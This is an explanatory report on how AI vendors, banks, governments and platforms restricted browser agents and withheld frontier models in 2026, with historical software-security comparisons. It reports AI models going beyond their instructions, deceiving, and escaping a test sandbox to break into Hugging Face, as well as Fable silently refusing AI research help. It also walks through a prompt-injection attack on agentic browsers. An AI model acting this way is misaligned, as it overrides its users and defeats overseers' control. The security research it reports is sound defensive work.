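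The ban on downloads did not carry over from Atlas to the ChatGPT desktop app. The Atlas release notes record no loosening of the ban up to March 2026, but ChatGPT can start downloads in the new app and "may ask" before saving a file, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI used a new product to drop a restriction, whereas Microsoft had used Edge and Windows 7 to drop dangerous features.

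Other defaults became stricter. ChatGPT now asks before using a new website, a step that the launch rules for Atlas did not mention. The app's browser also keeps its own cookies and logins, so the agent starts without access to accounts the user has opened in Chrome. OpenAI also offers a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers and can continue a task after the user leaves. When a site needs a password, the user enters it in a form that the model can't read, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Until that login expires, later tasks can use the account without the user entering the password again.

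A user who wants fewer barriers can install the extension, which works inside their normal, signed-in Chrome. It also asks about each new site, but OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a setting, labeled "Elevated Risk", that turns those questions off. No such setting exists for browsing history, so the agent must ask every time before reading it.

In all these browsers, OpenAI still requires ChatGPT to ask the user before the most serious actions, including purchases, deletions and sharing personal information, even on websites the user has allowed.

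### The Windows switch

Microsoft took a more cautious approach in Windows 11. In November 2025 it began letting members of its testing programme try Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in ordinary programs. The agent works only when a setting called "experimental agentic features" is on, and it is off by default.

Only an administrator can turn on the Windows setting for agentic features, which turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Windows then creates a separate account for each agent and a workspace where it can run programs while the user does something else. The agent doesn't have full access to the user's account, but it can request access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders.

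In the first version, Windows let agents read and change files in all six folders whenever they needed to. Users could block this access only by turning the whole feature off. For many people, those folders hold nearly everything they would mind losing. Microsoft warned on the same page that hidden instructions in a document could lead an agent to leak data or install malicious software.

Preview versions from about December 2025 added a second barrier. Windows now asks for consent when an agent requests files from the six folders, and the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The choice applies to all six folders together, so someone who wants help sorting photos must also give the agent access to Documents. The change still clearly tightened the limits, and Microsoft made it while only testers had the feature.

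The main switch was still off by default in June 2026, and only an administrator can turn it on. This stops most employees from doing so on company computers. The restriction is much weaker at home, because a PC's owner is usually its administrator and can turn the switch on in a few clicks.

Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* (2026) reports that in April Microsoft began testing a separate feature that lets users start agents from the Windows search box and follow their progress in the taskbar. The first agent was Researcher, which compiles reports. The feature was also off by default, but Microsoft opened it to other companies' agents, so developers have a reason to want more people to turn it on.

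### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested how much these limits differ across seven browsers or extensions with built-in AI. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 and reported them in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

The same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995, stops one website from reading or changing another's content. If someone has a malicious page open in one tab and their bank in another, the malicious page can't read the account balance. The rule also applies when one page displays another inside it, as a news site does with an advertisement.

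A person can read both parts of such a page, and so can some agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test websites on two separate domains to find out which agents could do so, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Their attack works like this:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame displaying a page from another site with private information.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
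3. Hidden text tells the agent to include the framed content and type the summary into a form.
4. The agent obeys, and the form sends the private information to the attacker.

The agent carries information between sites without the browser breaking the policy that separates them. That policy then protects the information only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the attack on Atlas in agent mode. They found that it could also work on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if the agent obeyed the hidden text. The other three, Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode, gave their agents less access and had stronger security.

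The attack is limited because many sensitive sites don't let other pages display them in a frame, and modern browsers often withhold the cookies that would show the user as logged in. An attack by a malicious advertisement inside a sensitive page avoids these obstacles. The results are also from early versions. Atlas has since closed, and Anthropic has added its check on Claude's actions, which may well block a transfer the user never requested.

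Some of the products could also mix up information from different sites in their memory. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that an agent keeps a record of its instructions and of what it has seen on web pages, and uses it to decide what to do next. Roesner suspects that an agent loses track of where information came from when it compresses its memory. It might then mistake a stranger's instruction for the user's, even if it would have recognised the instruction as a stranger's on the original page.

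Such weaknesses can be hard to repair, as Perplexity's Comet browser shows. In August 2025 Brave's security team demonstrated that a Reddit post could take control of Comet when a user asked for a summary. The agent could then look up the user's email address and fetch a login code from Gmail. Perplexity tried to fix the vulnerability, but Brave later found that it remained, according to Willison. Brave had an interest in the result because it was developing a rival product, but it published enough detail for others to judge the attack.

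The Washington researchers told all seven vendors about their findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products. However, the researchers published their test sites and prompts so others could repeat the experiments.

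### Do competing vendors settle on the same limits?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that in early 2026 vendors gave their browser agents widely varying access. Some agents received only limited information about a page, while others used the browser much as a person would. The difference didn't come from the models. The researchers found Firefox with Claude as its agent the least risky of the seven they tested, but they singled out Claude for Chrome for particular caution because an extension can insert its own code into web pages.

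The cautious products were also the least capable, so their makers were giving something up. In a University of Washington article, Roesner said companies were releasing agentic browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". Mozilla, Brave and Microsoft resisted some of that pressure, at least for a time. People already used their browsers for other purposes, so they may have had less reason to hurry. Google was in the same position but gave its agent more access.

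By late 2026 some vendors were offering users very similar choices, though with different defaults.

| Product | What the choice covers | Ask the user | Let a model check | Don't ask or check | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Browser actions | "Manually approve" | "Automatically approve" | "Skip all approvals" | Model checks, in the Cowork panel |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Opening websites | "Always ask" | "Auto approve" | "Always allow" | Asks before each new site |
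| Windows 11 preview | Opening six personal folders | "Ask every time" | – | "Allow always" | Asks |

The first two products use similar names for different settings. In ChatGPT, "Auto approve" lets a model decide only whether a web address looks safe, and the user still confirms a booking or payment. In Claude, "Automatically approve" also covers most actions within the page. Someone who chose the middle option in both products would therefore supervise much less of Claude's work than of ChatGPT's.

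Websites may impose their own limits where vendors don't. OpenAI warns that some sites block its cloud browser, and Amazon has gone to court to keep Comet out of its store.

The vendors agree most closely on purchases. OpenAI and Google make their agents ask before buying, and Anthropic's agent either asks or refuses. A customer will notice an unwanted purchase on the next bank statement and know whom to blame, but may never find out that an agent leaked part of an email to an advertisement. The seven browsers differed most on the kind of access that allows such a leak.

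## How long do AI companies hold back models they have built?

Vendors sold their browser agents with limits, but an AI company can also keep a whole model from the public by giving it only to chosen customers or not releasing it at all. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did this in 2026, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already launched. Most of the delays lasted weeks.

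| Model | Held back in 2026 | Who decided | Who had access | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April to 9 June | Anthropic | Over 50 organisations at first | Anthropic released a public version with safeguards, Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | No customers | Anthropic added a safeguard and the government lifted its order |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies at first | OpenAI released it after more testing |
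| GPT-6 Astra | August to early September | OpenAI | – | OpenAI released it in stages, with some hacking abilities blocked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | OpenAI | – | OpenAI dropped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | Google | Selected users | – |

### Mythos and its public version

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical systems. Criminals could use such flaws to break in, so Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could repair them: Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and eight other partners, plus over 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to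 *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but announced no plan to sell it more widely.

The public got most of the model's abilities within about ten weeks. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its existing partners, both built on the same underlying model. When classifiers in Fable detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

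Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released the model to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such a model once it had better safeguards, and it published tests of them at the launch. People offered rewards for breaking the safeguards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

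Commercial pressure may even have sped up work on the safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and accepted that the safeguards would block many harmless requests. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. A company with no plans to sell the model would have had less reason to hurry.

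The restriction on the model's most dangerous abilities has lasted longer than the restriction on the model itself. In late November, more than seven months after the first announcement, Anthropic still offered the version of *Claude Mythos 5.2* with fewer safeguards only to vetted organisations. It has expanded that group, though, adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries and later setting up programmes to which security teams and life scientists can apply.

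Anthropic also relaxed a condition for using these models. In June it required every customer to let it store their requests for 30 days so it could investigate attacks. By November, some approved security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not store their requests could keep that agreement while using Mythos 5.2.

Users objected to one of Fable's limits. At launch, the model gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user, which the policy analyst Dean Ball called "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic quickly responded to the complaints by having Fable tell users when it refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model, but kept the restriction itself.

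### Astra, delayed and then shelved

OpenAI's first delay also concerned hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on a model called Astra but would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

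The release began less than four weeks later. By 4 September a limited set of organisations had GPT-6 Astra, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web (2026). It was the first OpenAI model to reach "critical", the highest danger level on the company's scale, for cybersecurity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code. OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, but planned to let trusted users do more. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had replaced a delay with a restriction inside the product.

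OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its instructions without checking back. A vendor can block questions about hacking, but blocking a topic would not have solved this problem, because a model may deceive its user during any task.

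OpenAI then released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

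OpenAI also lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it may seem. Its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and it had a successor ready within about two months of the planned launch. A vendor that withdraws its only agent loses its whole business, not just an upgrade. Still, this is the only case in the table in which a company abandoned a finished model over its safety tests, and it did so shortly before the launch.

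Companies can limit access to a model for reasons other than safety. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October 2026, when it took first place on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was still competitive a month later, when it scored 53.9% on a test of business tasks in Anthropic's own comparison, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. A company may limit access to a strong model because it lacks the computers to serve everyone, or because it wants to find faults with a small group first. Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its standard subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5, so capacity may have been a secondary reason for limiting that model too.

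### When the government decides

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that this was a narrow bypass and that other public models could do the same. It argued that applying the government's standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases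 through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted its controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

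OpenAI limited the release of its next model under softer government pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, although it had planned an open launch. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer.

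OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further tests by a Commerce Department centre. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed source says the government approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

The official was formally correct, since an executive order of 2 June had made early government access to new models voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. But ten days later the Commerce Department took a product made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, off the market, and OpenAI received its request soon after. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls became an implicit threat to every later model. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration,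 accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, suggesting that officials were less concerned about the model than about punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military uses of Claude. Outsiders can't easily test either view because the government has kept its rules secret. It reportedly finished the framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished.

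Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The companies publicly opposed them and worked with the government to end them quickly, as one would expect of companies with products to sell. But the government was able to slow two rivals within two weeks of each other, which no company could have done alone.

### Promises to pause

Companies have also promised in advance to hold back under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

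This is the two-vendor problem described earlier, in which the vendor that withholds alone does worst. Critics reply that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build such AI first. The organisers cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

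Two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview anyway. This counts in its favour, but withholding a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, which would have let rivals catch up. The limited release mainly delayed revenue. Anthropic kept training new models while Mythos Preview was restricted, and announced three successors by November. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop developing models if safety required it.

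Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI argues that a safeguard protects few people if attackers can use a rival's model instead. But a rival with the same exception could then cite OpenAI's looser safeguards to justify loosening its own, so one careless release might lower standards at several companies, one after another. The public announcement is probably the most useful of the conditions, because it would let outsiders see this happening.

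The 2025 revision also drew criticism because OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as the mass production of political disinformation, as a danger to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in Fortune (2025) whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to deal with such misuse through the terms of service, since testing for it in advance is hard.

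### How much time can withholding buy?

Holding back a model that could help criminals is useful only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. How long that takes depends first on how far behind the nearest rival is. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing only about a third as much text. The real gap was probably shorter, because OpenAI had already been demonstrating Sol to the government for a month.

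One test, run by the rival itself, doesn't prove that the two models were equally dangerous. In OpenAI's trials against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack without help. But by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

A rival's model doesn't necessarily help attackers, because the rival can restrict it too, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models set a stricter limit on how long holding a model back can work, because anyone can download and run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

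The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. That estimate measures general ability and is more than a year old, so the gap in hacking ability may be longer or shorter. The table uses it alongside two longer gaps to show how much the results depend on the length of the gap.

| If open-weight models trail by | Share of that time used by a 10-week delay | Longest delay that still keeps the ability from attackers |
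|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 3 months |
| 6 months | 38% | 6 months |
| 12 months | 19% | 12 months |

Anthropic's ten-week delay took up most of the time before attackers could download a comparable model, by the shortest estimate of that gap. By the longest estimate, a delay about five times as long could still have been useful. The same limit applies to the abilities that Anthropic still reserves for vetted organisations. If the gap is six months, attackers could have downloaded a model comparable to Mythos Preview by October 2026, but not one comparable to the stronger Mythos 5.2.

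In tests after the Amazon report, Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. These included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Since even Haiku succeeded, the task was too easy to separate models that are good at hacking from those that are not. The result supports Anthropic's complaint about the order, but it doesn't measure how far Kimi still trails on difficult attacks.

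Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, because rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers much more easily once that model is public. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude in this way, and it built one of Fable's classifiers to detect them.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws before attackers had anything similar, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, which many Java users never did. Ten weeks is enough to update a bank's servers, but probably not the software in millions of old routers.

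None of this applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved it because the model behaved deceptively, and a rival's release would not have changed that. Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's customers, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The safety benefit of withholding an unreliable model therefore lasts as long as the company withholds it, while the case for withholding a dangerous but obedient model steadily weakens.

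### Limits agreed between companies

If competition limits how long a company can hold back a model, rivals could extend that time by agreeing to hold back together. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control.

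An agreement needs a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute and use it to compare models of very different designs on the same text.

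Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could keep its model's perplexity within a limit while making the model much better at tasks. Kaplan expected the measure to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

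Anthropic had proposed a narrower agreement in June, after its dispute with the government. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
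- how easily others could find it

The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second if Anthropic is right that the method was narrow. With such a scale, the government might have asked for a fix instead of stopping the model. The scale would suit Anthropic, but it would also give officials a published reason to act when a jailbreak scored high on all four criteria.

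A common jailbreak scale would make it harder for a government or a company to withdraw a model over a minor fault, so such withdrawals would become rarer. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would lead companies to hold back for longer, because each would know that its main rivals were waiting too. The companies would still need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating, both of which are harder to arrange than a common scale. Developers who publish their models' weights would also have to join, or the agreement could delay the most dangerous abilities only until one of those developers caught up.

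## What has made vendors tighten their products?

The agreement that Altman and Brockman proposed would have AI companies restrict themselves together. In the past, vendors have more often tightened a product alone, after large customers, platform owners, judges or lawmakers made the old settings hard to keep. These groups differ in how long after the harm they got results, and it isn't always clear that the harm caused the change.

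### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* (2002). A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. But Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so many owners of infected machines didn't know they were running a web server and had no reason to look for the patch. A second worm, Nimda, appeared on 18 September and used IIS as one of several ways to spread.

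The next day John Pescatore, the Gartner analyst who had thought the Outlook update rushed, published *Nimda Worm Shows You Can't Always Patch Fast Enough* (2001). He advised companies hit by both worms to start investigating other web servers, such as Apache. This was a realistic threat to Microsoft, since Apache was free and already popular.

Bill Gates sent his "Trustworthy Computing" memo to Microsoft's staff on 15 January 2002, six months after the Code Red worm and four months after the Nimda worm. He wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He also wanted products to be secure when first installed. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

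The main result reached customers in April 2003, when Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 without IIS installed by default. If administrators installed it, it served only static pages until they turned on more functions. The change came 21 months after Code Red, and Microsoft has kept IIS off by default ever since.

The attacks clearly influenced Gates, who mentioned the previous year's computer viruses and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 in the memo. Gartner's influence is harder to establish. Gates didn't mention its advice, and Microsoft had released a tool for locking down IIS in August 2001, before Nimda appeared. Large customers were also complaining. In March 2002 John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, said publicly that the Air Force would give its business to companies with more secure products. The Air Force stayed with Microsoft, but under a 2004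 agreement it got Windows and Office in one standard configuration with stricter settings.

The memo had less lasting influence on features that customers valued. Office 2007 made macros easier to enable, and Microsoft left AutoRun on for most users until 2011.

### Blaster and the firewall that was already there

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 26 days earlier. Windows XP included a firewall that would have stopped Blaster from getting in over the internet by blocking unrequested connections from other computers. But Microsoft had shipped XP in 2001 with the firewall off, and few home users found the setting.

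In October 2003, within two months of the Blaster worm's attack, Microsoft announced that it would turn the Windows XP firewall on by default. It finished Service Pack 2, the free update that did this, on 6 August 2004, almost exactly a year after the attack. Microsoft would probably have released a second service pack anyway, but Blaster is a convincing explanation for what went into it, because the announcement came so soon after the attack and the new default blocked the route that Blaster had used.

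The update was expensive for Microsoft because it took developers away from the next version of Windows, delaying a product the company could sell. The update also broke some existing programs. Microsoft let companies postpone the automatic installation until April 2005 so they could test their software first.

The firewall was partly a soft block. When a program tried to accept incoming connections, Windows showed a prompt with the choice to keep blocking it, and clicking "Unblock" created a standing exception. But most people rarely ran programs that needed incoming connections, so they saw few of these prompts and had little reason to turn the firewall off. More than 22 years later, it is still on by default in Windows.

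### Banks and the Hugging Face break-in

The nearest AI equivalent to those worms began with a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running experimental models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. Gil (2026), in *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own*, describes how they got out:

1. The agents exploited a flaw in a server that OpenAI used to download software packages, which gave them access to the internet.
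2. They found login credentials that someone had left exposed.
3. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for information that would improve their test scores.

Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May.

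Several large and mid-sized American banks have since restricted their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They limit how long an agent can work and which systems it can reach, and deny it access to passwords and records. They also keep test environments separate from the systems that run the bank, and plan how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Gil adds that some are considering "kill switches" and ways to detect when an agent starts using an employee's credentials.

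Reuters published its report on 23 November, so the banks responded within about four months. The evidence that the incident caused the restrictions is fairly direct. People familiar with the matter gave it as the reason, and several banks set up teams to find out whether the same thing could happen to them. But the sources were anonymous, and Reuters notes that banks had already begun limiting their internal agents.

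These restrictions don't change the product. A bank that stops its agent after an hour has changed its own settings, and the vendor can still sell the same agent to everyone else. OpenAI couldn't respond by changing a default either, since the models that escaped were experimental and not yet on sale. The pressure on vendors comes from lost or delayed sales. One source told Reuters that the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models, which gives vendors a reason to offer stricter controls, much as Gartner's advice did for Microsoft. Neither Reuters nor Gil names a vendor that has tightened an agent because a bank demanded it.

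Banks have also restricted their customers' agents. Axios reported in October that unvetted agents were getting into American bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America were hurrying to contain the risk. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes banks keeping agents out of accounts. Meta and OpenAI had been promoting personal assistants, called Muse and Dots, that could handle everyday tasks.

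Wells Fargo, by contrast, introduced a customer agreement on 24 November that treats any transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, unless the law provides otherwise. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an $80 electricity bill, and a hidden instruction makes it send $800 to a stranger. The agreement puts the loss on the customer, who would have to rely on the law to recover the money.

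Wells Fargo's terms resemble the British rule on disputed withdrawals that Anderson blamed for making banks careless. The terms may discourage people from using agents, but they put little pressure on the agents' makers, because a single customer who loses $800 has much less influence over Meta or OpenAI than a bank would.

### Platform owners

The owner of an operating system, browser or website can restrict other companies' products without their consent. In January 2013, Apple and Mozilla took about a day to block Java. But platform owners also have to keep their own users happy, as Microsoft found with Windows Vista.

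Windows XP gave most home users full administrator rights, so any malicious program they ran had those rights too. Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, ran programs with ordinary rights and asked the user before letting a program change the whole system. Microsoft's David Cross told a conference in 2008 that the prompts were there "to annoy users". He meant that complaints would push developers to write programs that didn't need administrator rights.

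The plan worked rather well. Microsoft's *User Account Control* (2008) reported that the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, a drop of 78%. But users disliked the prompts so much that Microsoft reduced them in Windows 7, less than three years after Vista's launch. The new default let many of Windows' own components make changes without a prompt. By then developers had rewritten many of their programs, so part of the benefit remained after Microsoft loosened the restriction.

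Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents*, reported on 3 October that Apple was planning a similar intervention for agents, with stricter controls because they were gaining access to users' sensitive files, messages and browsing history. The Mac's Full Disk Access setting lets a program read nearly everything the user has stored, including mail, messages and backups. This suits a backup program, which has to copy everything, but an agent that only needs to sort some invoices gets the same access if the user turns the setting on.

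The announcement alone may lead some developers to request less access, as Google's NPAPI deadline seems to have done with plug-ins. Apple would be responding to a general risk, so its delay can't be measured from a single attack. Apple also has a commercial interest, because its own software already has deep access to the Mac, while its rivals' agents have to request it.

Online shops have their own rules for agents. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, contrasts eBay, which bans agents that buy on a customer's behalf, with Shopify, which requires such agents to include a human review step. Shopify's rule could help preserve an ask-first restriction on purchases, because an agent that bought without confirmation would break the rule in Shopify's shops, whether its vendor was the first to drop the restriction or was copying a rival.

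Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, the month Muse launched. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see passwords and that the details went into secure storage. Amazon imposed the block over disputed access, not a known theft, and it stopped people from using Muse on Amazon without changing Muse itself.

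### Controls for administrators

Vendors can also keep a function and let companies restrict it. Microsoft did this in March 2016 with an optional macro policy, about 15 months after its own researchers warned of a surge in macro attacks.

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft described a set of controls that would narrow an agent's access while it is working. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains how the parts would fit together:

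- **Dynamic Permissions** would give the agent only the access its task requires, for as long as the task lasts. The agent could never have more access than the employee responsible for it.
- **Dynamic Agent Risk** would keep assessing what the agent does, using signals from the company's data, devices and networks.
- **Dynamic Conditional Access** would use that assessment to reduce the agent's access or ask a person to approve an action.

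Suppose an agent is updating supplier records and opens an invoice from an unknown sender. The system could let it keep reading the records but not change them. If its behaviour became more suspicious, the company could isolate it or shut it down. An ordinary permission, by contrast, stays the same for the whole task, even if the agent reads something malicious halfway through.

This should also produce fewer prompts than asking about every action, provided the system detects the risk. A well-written hidden instruction might make the agent do something that looks like normal work, which would keep the risk score low.

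What prompted the new controls is unclear. Microsoft introduced Project Perception, the security programme behind them, on 27 July. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month, but the programme first concentrated on attacks from outside. Microsoft says the controls are needed because agents may encounter untrusted material or go beyond their assignment. The controls closely match what the banks were doing for themselves, so customer demand is a plausible cause, though there is no evidence that any particular customer asked for them.

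Microsoft was also expanding a tool that detects which agents employees are running, increasing the number of agent types it covers from 25 to 60, including Claude Code and Codex. This could help companies find unapproved agents. But, like the macro policy, these tools do little for people at home.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon went to court to block Perplexity's Comet browser, and later blocked Muse without a court's help. Comet has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, a short text that browsers and other software send to websites to show what they are. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't distinguish the agent from a human customer.

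Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. On 31 October it sent a letter demanding that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" (Amazon, 2025). It sued four days later.

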